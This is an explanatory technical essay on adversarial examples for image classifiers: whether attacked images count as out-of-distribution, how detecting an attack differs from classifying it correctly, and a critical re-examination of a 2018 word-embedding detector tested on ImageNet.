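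Suppose a tenth of the 3,072 directions have a standard deviation of only 0.005, a little over one brightness step, and the perturbation is spread evenly over all directions. A perturbation of 1/255 now raises the sum by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.06 before, and the corresponding detector would flag about 78% of attacked images, up from 5.7%. The perturbation is the same size as before, and a person would still not notice it. Whether small attacks are OOD by density therefore depends mainly on the directions in which clean images hardly vary, and a defender has to estimate these from data.

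### Do attacks leave the data manifold?

In the extreme case, images don't vary in some directions. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. If so, almost any perturbation will move an image off the surface, to a place where the data distribution has no probability.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether attacks push images off the data manifold. Nobody knows the manifold of natural photographs, so they built a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. A program generates its images by randomly moving, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For any attacked image, they could search the program's settings for the closest image it could produce.

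For almost every adversarial example from a white-box attack of up to 40 gradient steps with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the closest image on the manifold was the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly to the manifold.

They found the same pattern on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, where they had to approximate the manifold around each image using its 50 nearest neighbours. Some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so an attacked image that changes one of them has zero probability under the data distribution, even though a perturbed 5 is still a 5. This is hard to reconcile with Grosse and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples still fit the real distribution of their class.

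These results are good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but harmless noise would probably leave it in the same way. A FONTS image has 784 pixels, while the program can vary only six settings once the letter and font are fixed. A random perturbation would have less than 1% of its squared length along a flat six-dimensional surface, so it too would be almost perpendicular to it. A detector that measured distance from the manifold perfectly would therefore flag slightly grainy images along with the attacked ones.

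Some adversarial examples also stay on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues made these by adjusting the settings of the program that generated the images instead of the pixels. For datasets without such a program, they trained a generative network for each class and adjusted its inputs. On EMNIST, one such change removed the tail of a handwritten 8. They required the true label to stay the same, so that the classifier's answer was wrong.

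Such adversarial examples were considerably harder to find than ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues regard them as generalization errors, like the mistakes a classifier makes on new clean images, and found that they became less common as the classifier's test error fell. These examples are in-distribution when judged by density. Adversarial examples are therefore not off the manifold by definition, even if every FGSM image were off it.

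It is less clear how well the result applies to small perturbations of photographs. An $\epsilon$ of 0.3 is far larger than researchers usually use on photographs, and letters on a plain background have an unusually simple structure. Stutz and colleagues report that their findings also hold for transfer attacks. They also tried photographs of faces, but their generative networks approximated that manifold poorly and produced many unrealistic images.

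### Statistical tests on batches of images

Grosse and colleagues studied the question without assuming a manifold. They used a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two batches of data could have come from the same distribution. The test does not require a formula for either distribution.

The test looks for a function $h$ whose average value differs as much as possible between the two batches. For a batch $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a batch $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$, this largest difference is the maximum mean discrepancy:

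$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m h(x'_j) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a fixed family of functions. Two batches from the same distribution will differ a little by chance, so the tester resamples the data many times to estimate how large a difference chance usually produces. If the observed difference is much larger, the tester concludes that the distributions are different.

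Grosse and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data, using FGSM and other attacks. They report that it detected batches of 10 to 100 adversarial examples with high confidence, and that 50 were often enough. This supports the view that adversarial inputs come from a different distribution, at least for the attacks they tried. But they acknowledge that the test can't determine whether a single input is an attack.

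The Gaussian example shows why a batch is much easier to judge than a single image. At $\epsilon = 4/255$, the perturbation adds about one standard deviation to an image's squared length, and the detector catches only a quarter of attacked images. Averaging the squared length over 50 images shrinks the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven. The same perturbation therefore moves the batch average by almost seven of its own standard deviations, which makes the attacked batch easy to distinguish from a clean one.

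With enough images, a good two-sample test will detect any difference between distributions, however small. In the Gaussian example, about 4,400 images would be enough to move the average by four standard deviations even at $\epsilon = 1/255$. The test would also detect a slight change in brightness or file compression, so a positive result doesn't show that the difference is large or that an attacker caused it. An attacker who sends one perturbed image among thousands of clean ones hardly changes the average.

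To judge single inputs, Grosse and colleagues added an extra class to the classifier and trained it to assign adversarial examples to that class. On two of their three datasets, this caught over 80% of adversarial examples. On the third, it caught few, but the attacker needed a perturbation about 150% larger to fool the model. Black-box attacks were easier to catch than attacks computed directly on the defended model.

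This shows that a single attacked input can contain recognisable traces of the attack, but the classifier was trained on adversarial examples, unlike a detector trained only on clean data. Grosse and colleagues also note that later work defeated their approach with slower, optimization-based attacks.

### Do OOD detectors flag attacked images?

Chen and colleagues tried to support their definition with an experiment. They reasoned that if attacked images are in-distribution, OOD detectors should accept them. They attacked images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit $\epsilon$. The attack was white-box and targeted the classifier, not the detectors. It used ten steps and changed each pixel by at most 1/255.

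They then applied nine detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. The table shows the percentage of attacked images each one flagged.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 10.75 | 0.06 |
| ODIN (softmax confidence with rescaled logits and an adjusted input) | 4.02 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis (distance from class averages inside the network) | 7.13 | 4.29 |
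| Outlier Exposure (training includes examples of outliers) | 12.22 | 4.36 |
| Outlier Exposure with ODIN | 12.95 | 5.21 |
| Adversarial training | 7.69 | 3.14 |
| Adversarial training with clean outliers | 11.18 | 8.08 |
| ALOE (adversarial training with perturbed outliers) | 8.85 | 7.32 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 8.71 | 7.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples with small perturbations are closer to in-distribution data than to OOD data. The detection rates are low, but a detector that flagged images at random would flag only 5% of attacked images, the same share as clean ones. On CIFAR-10, eight of the nine detectors flagged more than 5% of attacked images, and the best flagged them about two and a half times as often as clean ones. If the test used all 10,000 test images, a difference of that size is far too large to be due to chance.

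The lowest detection rate in the table is also evidence that attacked images have a different distribution from clean ones. The softmax confidence detector flagged 0.06% of attacked CIFAR-100 images and 5% of clean ones, and these rates would be about the same if the distributions matched. PGD probably kept pushing images past the decision boundary until the network was very confident in a wrong label, so a detector that flags low confidence missed nearly all of them.

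A detector's failure to flag an input doesn't prove that the input is in-distribution. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and no attack, softmax confidence flagged only 18.28% of the images from the six datasets that Chen and colleagues used as outliers. When they attacked the detector, it accepted almost every outlier. They treat both results as failures of the detector and still call the outliers OOD. A low detection rate on attacked CIFAR images could likewise be a failure of the detector.

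The experiment therefore can't establish the definition, but the choice of definition changes how its results are judged. After the attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled only 25.38% of images correctly, so by Averly and Chao's standard a detector should have rejected about three quarters of them. The three detectors that used this network rejected between 4.02% and 10.75%, which would be a serious failure by that standard. By Chen and colleagues' standard, every rejection was a false alarm, and the detectors were right to accept the rest.

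## How does detecting an attack differ from classifying it correctly?

A classifier that receives an attacked image of a truck can label it "truck", give it another label or, if it has a detector, refuse to label it. Only the correct label counts as a success in robust classification, but a refusal also counts in detection, so detection looks easier. How much easier depends on the consequences of a refusal and on which inputs the detector should flag.

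### The two goals in one notation

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines both goals through error rates. For a classifier $f$ without a detector, the robust risk is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \ne y\}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image with true label $y$, and $\hat{x}$ is any image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, $x$ counts as a failure if even one $\hat{x}$ gets the wrong label. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images.

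A classifier with a detector has an extra output, $\bot$, which means "refused". Its robust risk with detection is

$$R_{\text{adv-det}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big]$$

The classifier must label the clean image correctly and either label each perturbed version correctly or reject it. If it didn't have to label the clean image correctly, a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

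Suppose a classifier correctly labels a clean image of a truck and half of its perturbed versions, and rejects the other half. It succeeds at robust detection on this image but fails at robust classification, which requires the correct label for every version. Tramèr also proves that a detector robust at $\epsilon$ could, with unlimited computing time, be used as a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, so the two goals are closer than this example suggests.

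Both definitions cover every perturbation within $\epsilon$, while a test with transferred FGSM images includes only one perturbation per clean image. Such a test can show that a system fails, but a good result doesn't show that the risk is low.

The two goals differ only in the loss they attach to a refusal:

| Goal | Correct label | Refusal | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classification | 0 | 1 | 1 |
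| Detection, with free refusals | 0 | 1 for a clean image, 0 for a perturbed one | 1 |
| Detection, with costly refusals | 0 | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |

### When is a refusal good enough?

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and $c$ for a refusal. If the classifier's best label is correct with probability $p$, giving that label has an expected penalty of $1 - p$. The classifier should refuse when this exceeds $c$, which happens when $p < 1 - c$.

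*ATRO* (2020), which trains two-class classifiers that can refuse, assumes that $c$ is below 1/2. Refusing doesn't help when $c$ is higher, because the more likely of two labels is right at least half the time. With ten classes, $p$ can be as low as 0.1, so refusing can be worthwhile for any $c$ below 0.9. In practice, the classifier has to estimate $p$, usually from its softmax confidence, and an attack can make that estimate badly wrong.

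Refusing to classify an input causes few problems when someone can review it and the decision can wait. For example, a website that screens uploaded photographs can hold a suspicious one until an employee has looked at it. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies how to limit refusals in the extreme case where the classifier may never give a wrong label.

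A self-driving vehicle can't wait for a person to review each input its detector rejects. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving system that rejects a slightly perturbed "speed limit 60" sign. The system may then be unable to choose a response, so a person has to intervene. If the system could have classified the sign correctly, the detector has made the outcome worse.

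An attacker may also want the system to refuse an input. In the earlier three-class example, lowering the first logit by 1 leaves the label unchanged but reduces the confidence to 0.67, which is low enough for a refusal if the threshold is 0.7. Under the linear approximation, this takes a perturbation less than half the size needed to change the label. An attacker could use refusals to stop a vehicle, or to send reviewers more suspicious images than they can check.

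Chen, Raghuram and colleagues make the penalty for a refusal depend on the size of the perturbation. The penalty is highest for clean images and never rises as the perturbation grows. In the simplest version, refusing an image with a perturbation of size $r$ carries a penalty of 1 if $r \le \alpha_0 \epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Setting $\alpha_0 = 0$ penalizes only refusals of clean images, as in Tramèr's definition, while setting $\alpha_0 = 1$ counts every refusal within $\epsilon$ as an error, as in robust classification. The total robust loss is the average over images of the highest penalty an attacker can cause, through either a wrong label or a refusal.

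### Three kinds of input a detector might flag

Detection papers often merge three targets:

- inputs that somebody has manipulated
- inputs that the classifier gets wrong
- inputs that look unusual compared with the training data.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses "ambiguity rejection" for refusing inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong and "novelty rejection" for refusing inputs unlike the training data. Both kinds of input can occur without an attacker.

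Whether an image has been manipulated, whether it is misclassified and whether it looks unusual are separate questions. A transferred adversarial image that fails to fool the classifier has been manipulated but is still classified correctly. A badly written clean 7 that the classifier reads as a 1 is misclassified, although nobody has manipulated it. A photograph taken in heavy fog may look unusual even though nobody has tampered with it and the classifier labels it correctly.

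Many researchers tested white-box attacks on undefended networks, which mislabel nearly every attacked image, so they could easily overlook the difference between manipulation and error. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD, and it labelled only 0.22% of the images correctly. An adversarially trained network labelled 53.58% correctly. A detector that flagged every manipulated image would discard those correct labels, so Pang and colleagues argue that a detector should flag inputs the classifier will mislabel rather than every manipulated input.

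A detector can also flag transferred adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly. In Wang and colleagues' FGSM test, Swin mislabelled only about a fifth of the transferred images, so flagging them all would mean refusing about four correctly labelled images for every error prevented.

Flagging a manipulated input is useful even when the classifier labels it correctly. Failed attempts may help an investigator identify the attacker and their method. The operator can then block the attacker while still accepting the classifier's correct labels.

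### A higher detection rate can mean a less safe system

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 transferred images, and the classifier mislabels 400 of them. Suppose also that two detectors flag the same share of clean images but differ on the transferred ones.

| | No detector | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 0 | 500 | 400 |
| Misclassified images flagged | 0 | 200 | 350 |
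| Correctly labelled images flagged | 0 | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong labels that get through | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| Correct labels that get through | 600 | 300 | 550 |

Detector B has a lower total loss than detector A, although A is better by the usual measure, with a detection rate of 50% compared with 40% for B. A lets through four times as many wrong labels and refuses six times as many images that the classifier got right. If each refusal counts as $c$ wrong labels, the total loss is $200 + 500c$ for A and $50 + 400c$ for B, so B is better for any $c \geq 0$.

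Detector A flags half of the misclassified images and half of the correctly labelled ones. It may respond to the perturbation, but its response is unrelated to whether the perturbation worked. Of the 500 images it accepts, 300 (60%) have the right label, the same share as with no detector. Detector B accepts 600 images, of which 550 (about 92%) have the right label.

Accuracy on the accepted inputs and coverage, the share of inputs that the system labels, together describe this better than a detection rate. Detector A has 60% accuracy at 50% coverage, and B has 92% at 60%. Recent work on refusal uses both measures. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes judging a classifier jointly by the quality of its predictions and the share of inputs it decides. *AbstainGNN* (2026) divides training methods into those that penalize each refusal and those that fix the coverage and then find the most accurate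 subset of inputs.

### An early experiment with an outlier class

In 2017, Grosse and colleagues tested their outlier class, an extra class for adversarial examples, on MNIST and reported all three outcomes separately. They trained an ordinary network, attacked it, and then trained a new network on batches of two-thirds clean digits and one-third attacked digits. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the new network flagged about 0.5% of clean digits as outliers.

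In the black-box test, the attacker had the same training data as the defender and used it to train a surrogate, either an ordinary network or one with its own outlier class. The table shows the defended network's results on FGSM images from each surrogate, in percent. "Recovered" means that the network gave the label of the original digit.

| Surrogate | $\epsilon$ | Recovered | Flagged | Misclassified |
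|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 42.67 | 55.72 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary | 0.275 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| With outlier class | 0.1 | 17.64 | 81.64 | 0.72 |

The detector flagged only 55.72% of the adversarial images in the first row, but the network mislabelled just 1.61% of them because it classified most of the unflagged ones correctly. Some of these perturbations would probably not have fooled an undefended network either, so not every correct classification is evidence that the defence worked.

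The attack in the third row, which uses a surrogate with an outlier class, causes fewer than half as many errors as the attack in the first row but many more refusals. If a refusal counts a tenth as much as an error, the loss per 100 images is about 7.2 in the first row and 8.9 in the third, so the third attack does more damage overall. The first attack is worse for the defender only if a refusal counts less than about 3% as much as an error.

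These results depend on the attack used in training. The network in the table was trained on FGSM images with $\epsilon = 0.275$, and it flagged every transferred image with the same $\epsilon$. When Grosse and colleagues attacked an FGSM-trained network directly with JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, the network flagged 9.63% of the images and misclassified the other 90.37%.

### Training a classifier to refuse

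Later researchers trained the classifier itself to be unsure about attacked images, so that a confidence threshold could catch them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, start from adversarial training, which teaches a network to give attacked images their true label with high confidence. They argue that a network can't sensibly extend this confidence to perturbations larger than those it has seen. Their method, CCAT, instead teaches it to become less confident as the perturbation grows. For an attacked image with perturbation $\delta$, the training target is

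$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \cdot \text{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \quad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

The term $\text{onehot}(y)$ gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, and $1/K$ spreads the probability evenly over the $K$ classes. The target is the ordinary label when $\delta = 0$ and becomes the uniform distribution when the perturbation reaches its full size $\epsilon$. Half of each training batch is clean, so the network still learns to label clean images confidently. Stutz and colleagues then set a threshold that rejects at most 1% of the clean images that the network labels correctly.

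The formula also explains a weakness of CCAT. Stutz and colleagues illustrate the formula with $\rho = 10$. At that value, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and ten classes, a perturbation of 0.02 lowers the target for the true class to about 0.55. Training thus lowers the network's confidence on digits it could easily classify. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues found this effect on MNIST. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at $\epsilon = 0.4$. But for 99.30% of test digits, they found a perturbation no larger than 0.02 that made CCAT reject the digit.

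Pang and colleagues tried to make the confidence score more informative. They started from the true confidence, which is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When the network's highest probability is above 1/2 and the predicted label is right, the true confidence equals that highest probability. If the predicted label is wrong, the true confidence is at most the remaining probability, which is less than 1/2. Comparing the true confidence with 1/2 would then separate right from wrong predictions perfectly, whatever caused the errors.

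Computing the true confidence requires the correct label, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate the true confidence. This network outputs a factor between 0 and 1, which they multiply by the ordinary confidence to get a "rectified" confidence. If the factor is accurate enough and the ordinary confidence is high enough, the rectified confidence also separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. They report that only about half of the attacked images meet these conditions.

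Rectified confidence gave only a small practical gain over ordinary confidence. With an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly labelled images, accuracy on the accepted images was 57.30% with ordinary confidence and 58.21% with rectified confidence. In a similar test, accuracy was 88.75% with the true confidence and 57.23% with ordinary confidence. Most of the difficulty is therefore in estimating the true confidence.

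The make-up of the attacked group affects the results too. Pang and colleagues also tested AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that returns the clean original whenever it fails to fool the classifier. The network labelled 48.62% of these images correctly, and accuracy on the accepted ones was 84.32%, much higher than under PGD. Every correctly labelled image was clean, so flagging errors and flagging manipulation were the same task, which probably explains part of the difference.

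Chen, Raghuram and colleagues proposed a different rule, CPR. For each input, the system searches a small neighbourhood for an image that would get a different label and refuses if it finds one, so it refuses inputs close to the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier labels every clean image correctly, each clean image is at least $\frac{3}{4}\epsilon$ from the boundary, and the system refuses anything within $\frac{1}{4}\epsilon$ of the boundary. An image perturbed by less than $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon$ stays outside this band and still gets the correct label. A perturbation of the full $\epsilon$ can push an image across the boundary by at most $\frac{1}{4}\epsilon$, where the system refuses it, so the attacker can force a refusal but not an error.

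Real networks don't satisfy these assumptions, but the rule helped in experiments. The table compares total robust losses, where lower is better, for attacks limited to $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Refusing a perturbed image never counts as an error in the "free" columns, but in the "costly" columns it does if the perturbation is at most a tenth of $\epsilon$.

| Method | MNIST, free | MNIST, costly | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, costly |
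|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Penalizing refusals of slightly perturbed images raises CCAT's loss to the maximum but hardly affects the other methods. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of $\epsilon$ is less than one brightness step, so an attacker could cause those refusals only by submitting pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store. The MNIST result doesn't have this problem. Rectified confidence did slightly worse than an ordinary threshold, so the small gain that Pang and colleagues reported did not appear in this test. CPR did best, but its developers ran the comparison, and it still failed on over 40% of CIFAR-10 images.

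### Does a detection goal justify a black-box test?

Shalev and colleagues said they generated adversarial images in a black-box setting because they wanted to detect them, not propose a defence against them. They added that they weren't trying to label the images correctly.

Detecting an attack and classifying it correctly are different goals, but choosing detection doesn't determine which attacker to test against. In Tramèr's formulas, the goal determines the condition inside the braces, which defines what counts as a failure. The attacker's strength determines which perturbed images the system must face. We can combine either goal with a weak or a strong attacker.

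The argument needs another premise, such as that attackers cannot obtain the target model's parameters. That may be true of a private model, but it would justify a black-box test of robust classification equally well, so the choice of detection does not strengthen the argument.

Shalev and colleagues may only have wanted to test whether their detector's score responds to adversarial perturbations at all. A one-step transfer attack is a reasonable first test of that, but the result would be little evidence about security, because a real attacker could choose a stronger method.

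Other researchers with the same goal drew the opposite conclusion. A year earlier, Grosse and colleagues had argued that they had to consider the strongest attacker because they were designing a defence, and they tested both white-box and black-box attacks. *USAD* (2026), which looks for adversarial examples in batches of images, also tests attacks designed to reduce the detector's test statistic. These attacks lowered the detection rate, but the detector still caught about 82% of batches of ten.

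Grosse and colleagues tested a malware defence designed to detect attacks, and got very different results when they changed only the attacker's knowledge. The defence, an added outlier class, caught few of the JSMA attacks that they computed directly on the defended network. When they computed the attacks on an ordinary surrogate, the defended network flagged 98.6% and misclassified only 0.8%. When the surrogate had its own outlier class, the defended network flagged 47.1% and misclassified 35.8%.

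## What did the 2018 word-embedding experiment find?

Shalev and colleagues built a classifier that predicts word vectors instead of class probabilities. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning. Researchers compute these vectors from large collections of text, so that words used in similar ways, such as "truck" and "lorry", get similar vectors. The classifier predicts several word vectors for each image, and an input looks suspicious if these vectors are short or point to different labels.

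### How the classifier works

Shalev and colleagues replaced the usual one-hot label, which has a single 1 for the correct class, with five word vectors for the class name. Two came from the Skip-Gram method, two from GloVe and one from FastText, and each used a different combination of method and text collection.

An image first passes through a shared network. The result then goes to five heads, which are small networks of three layers each. Head $k$ produces a vector $f^k(x)$ and learns to match $e^k(y)$, the $k$-th word vector for the correct label $y$. The measure of error is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

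$$d_{\cos}(u, v) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The training loss adds up the distances for all $K$ heads:

$$\ell(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_{\cos}\big(e^k(y), f^k(x)\big)$$

To label a new image, the classifier chooses the class with the smallest total distance:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{k=1}^{K} d_{\cos}\big(e^k(y), f^k(x)\big)$$

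Shalev and colleagues report that this worked better than a majority vote among the heads. The detector then flags the image if the summed squared length of the outputs is below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|f^k(x)\|_2^2 < \alpha$$

Suppose a head's target is (1, 0) and its output is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so the distance is 0.1. An output of (8, 6) has the same distance, but its squared length is 100 instead of 1. Length therefore doesn't affect the training loss or the choice of label, but the detector uses only length.

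### Why would length reveal anything?

One conference reviewer wrote in the published reviews of Shalev and colleagues' paper that the procedure was not intuitive. The evidence for it was mostly empirical. During training, the output vectors for misclassified images were much shorter than those for correctly classified ones.

Later work found the same pattern in other networks. In *von Mises-Fisher Loss*, Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021) trained classifiers with a loss based on cosine similarity and used the length of the network's internal vector to separate correct from incorrect predictions. The AUROC was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.84 and 0.66 for ordinary softmax training. They suggest that an ambiguous image resembles training images with several labels, which pull its vector in different directions and leave it short if the pulls roughly cancel.

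Another possible reason is geometric. Changing only the length of an output leaves the cosine distance unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the output. A small perpendicular step makes a vector slightly longer, so outputs for common kinds of image, which training pushes many times, should tend to grow. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports results that fit this. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, outputs were slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images.

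Both explanations concern ambiguous or unfamiliar images. An attacked image may be neither to the network, since a perturbation can make the network's representation of a truck resemble that of a typical ship. The output vector could then be long and point to the wrong word.

### The attack on ImageNet

Shalev and colleagues tested attack detection on ImageNet, using the 645 of its 1,000 classes whose names had ready-made word vectors. Their shared network was DenseNet-121. They compared their method with an ensemble of five softmax classifiers, each a separate DenseNet-121 with its own random starting weights.

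They computed the attacks on a third network, VGG-19, using FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.007$, or about 1.8/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. They don't state the scale, however, and many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. If they applied the attack after that division, it changed pixels by less than half a brightness level.

The first detection rule used output length for the word-vector classifier and, presumably, softmax confidence for the ensemble. The results were almost identical (in percent):

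| Measure | Word-vector heads | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 89.58 | 88.66 |
| Attacked images accepted when 95% of clean images are accepted | 57.26 | 57.3 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, attacks as positives | 47.2 | 43.46 |
| The same, clean images as positives | 98.64 | 98.71 |

At a false rejection rate of 5%, both systems caught about 42.7% of the attacked images. Their AUROCs differ by 0.92 points, but Shalev and colleagues report only one figure per system, so the difference may well be chance. In their CIFAR-10 against SVHN test, the AUROC was 99.48% with one word vector per class, 98.52% with three and 99.1% with five. Changing the number and choice of vectors moved the AUROC by about as much as the two systems differed on attacked images.

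The five heads also had no consistent advantage over an ensemble on ordinary outliers. When trained on CIFAR-100, they did 8.3 points better on SVHN but 3.8 points worse on CIFAR-10, which shares some classes with CIFAR-100.

Attacked images were probably a small minority of the test set, around a tenth. The area under the precision-recall curve was 47% for attacks and 99% for clean images, but both would have been close to 90% if the set had contained equal numbers of each. Shalev and colleagues don't give the counts or explain how they chose the attacked images. They may have kept only the attacks that fooled a classifier, or generated fewer attacked images to begin with.

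### Detection by disagreement

The second rule compares the labels that the five heads would choose separately and ignores length. It flags an image unless all five agree. Shalev and colleagues applied the same rule to the five members of the ensemble. The word-vector heads flagged 62.04% of attacked images and 15.16% of clean ones, while the ensemble flagged 43.88% and 11.69%.

These figures are hard to compare directly because the heads also raised more false alarms. Shalev and colleagues therefore fixed the false rejection rate at 3% for both systems. At that rate, the heads detected 28.64% of attacked images and the ensemble detected 15.41%.

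They suggest that the difference arises because attacks transfer easily between softmax classifiers, and that different training targets reduce this transfer. All five members of the ensemble learn the same one-hot labels, in which every wrong class is equally far from the right one. If a perturbation makes a wolf look a little like a husky, nothing in these labels would make one member answer "husky" and another "fox". All five may make the same mistake, and the rule then accepts the image. Different word vectors put different labels close to "wolf", so the same perturbation could lead the heads to different answers.

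There are reasons to doubt this. The five heads share one DenseNet-121, so a perturbation that corrupts its features reaches all of them, whereas the ensemble's members share no weights. Word vectors computed from different texts also tend to be similar for the same pairs of words. The heads disagreed more often on clean images too, so some of the extra disagreement is unrelated to attacks.

*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) is the nearest thing to a test. Saito and Roy gave each class a random vector of 128 numbers as its target and attacked the resulting network with images computed on an ordinary softmax network. Under one of these attacks, Carlini and Wagner's, the network labelled 61.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 48.3% for a network that had one-hot targets and the same squared-error loss. On MNIST,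 the random vectors made no consistent difference.

This result supports the claim that unusual targets can weaken transfer, though the two networks also had different output functions. Saito and Roy compared separate networks, so their result doesn't show that five heads on one shared network will respond differently to the same perturbation.

The attacker could also adjust the surrogate, VGG-19. It was presumably an ordinary softmax classifier, so its training targets were more like the ensemble's than the word-vector heads'. A surrogate trained on word vectors might have fooled all five heads in the same way. When Saito and Roy adapted a white-box attack to their random targets, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.8% to 85.9%.

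### What if 1% of inputs are attacks?

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacked. The table applies the reported rates to this mixture:

| System and rule | Attacks caught, of 100 | Clean images flagged, of 9,900 | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, output length | 43 | 495 | 7.9% |
| Ensemble, confidence | 43 | 495 | 7.9% |
| Heads, any disagreement | 62 | 1,501 | 4.0% |
| Ensemble, any disagreement | 44 | 1,157 | 3.7% |
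| Heads, disagreement at 3% false rejections | 29 | 297 | 8.8% |
| Ensemble, disagreement at 3% false rejections | 15 | 297 | 4.9% |

At the last setting, about 9% of the word-vector heads' flags are correct, compared with 5% for the ensemble. Half of the heads' flags would be correct if attacks made up about 9.5% of all inputs.

The table also shows that disagreement was a poor way to use the ensemble. It caught 44 attacks with 1,157 false alarms, while the confidence rule caught 43 with only 495. The heads therefore beat the ensemble most clearly when it used disagreement. The two systems tied when each detected attacks with the score it used for ordinary outliers.

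### Was the method "very efficient"?

Shalev and colleagues called their method "very efficient" in detecting adversarial examples. This is too generous a description of the detection rates, since the method missed 57% of attacked images at a false rejection rate of 5%, and the disagreement rule missed 71% at 3%. "Efficient" is more defensible as a description of the computation required. The method matched the ensemble's AUROC with much less computation because its five heads share one large network, while the ensemble needs five.

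The test had other limits. It used one perturbation size and one surrogate, and its only comparison was with the ensemble. One reviewer asked for a comparison with LID, a detector designed for adversarial examples. Another thought VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 were so different that we could learn nothing useful about robustness from the test. That goes too far, since a real attacker may well have to use a surrogate unlike the target, but the mismatch probably did weaken the attack.

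The missing transfer rate matters most for the disagreement rule. The heads all agreed on about 38% of the attacked images, but we can't tell how often they agreed on the correct label rather than the same wrong one. Shalev and colleagues also don't report either system's accuracy on clean ImageNet images, although a reviewer asked for it. On CIFAR-100, the five heads labelled 78.23% of clean images correctly and the ensemble 81.38%.

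The experiment also had no control with random noise of the same size, so the heads may have been reacting partly to graininess. Some detectors are designed to react to such noise. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an ensemble whose members are trained to agree on clean images and disagree on randomly perturbed ones. Each member ranks all the labels, and the detector adds up each label's ranks. In an ensemble of five, "truck" gets a total of 5 if every member ranks it first, or 11 if three rank it first and two rank it fourth. The detector rejects an image when the lowest total is above a threshold. This detector would have been harder to beat than the 2018 ensemble, whose members were not trained to disagree.

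### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the ImageNet attack test. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists the method under "label space redesign" and notes that newer detectors use features from models trained on images and text together. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) adds GloVe vectors to the labels of CIFAR-100, but lists robustness to attacks as work in progress.

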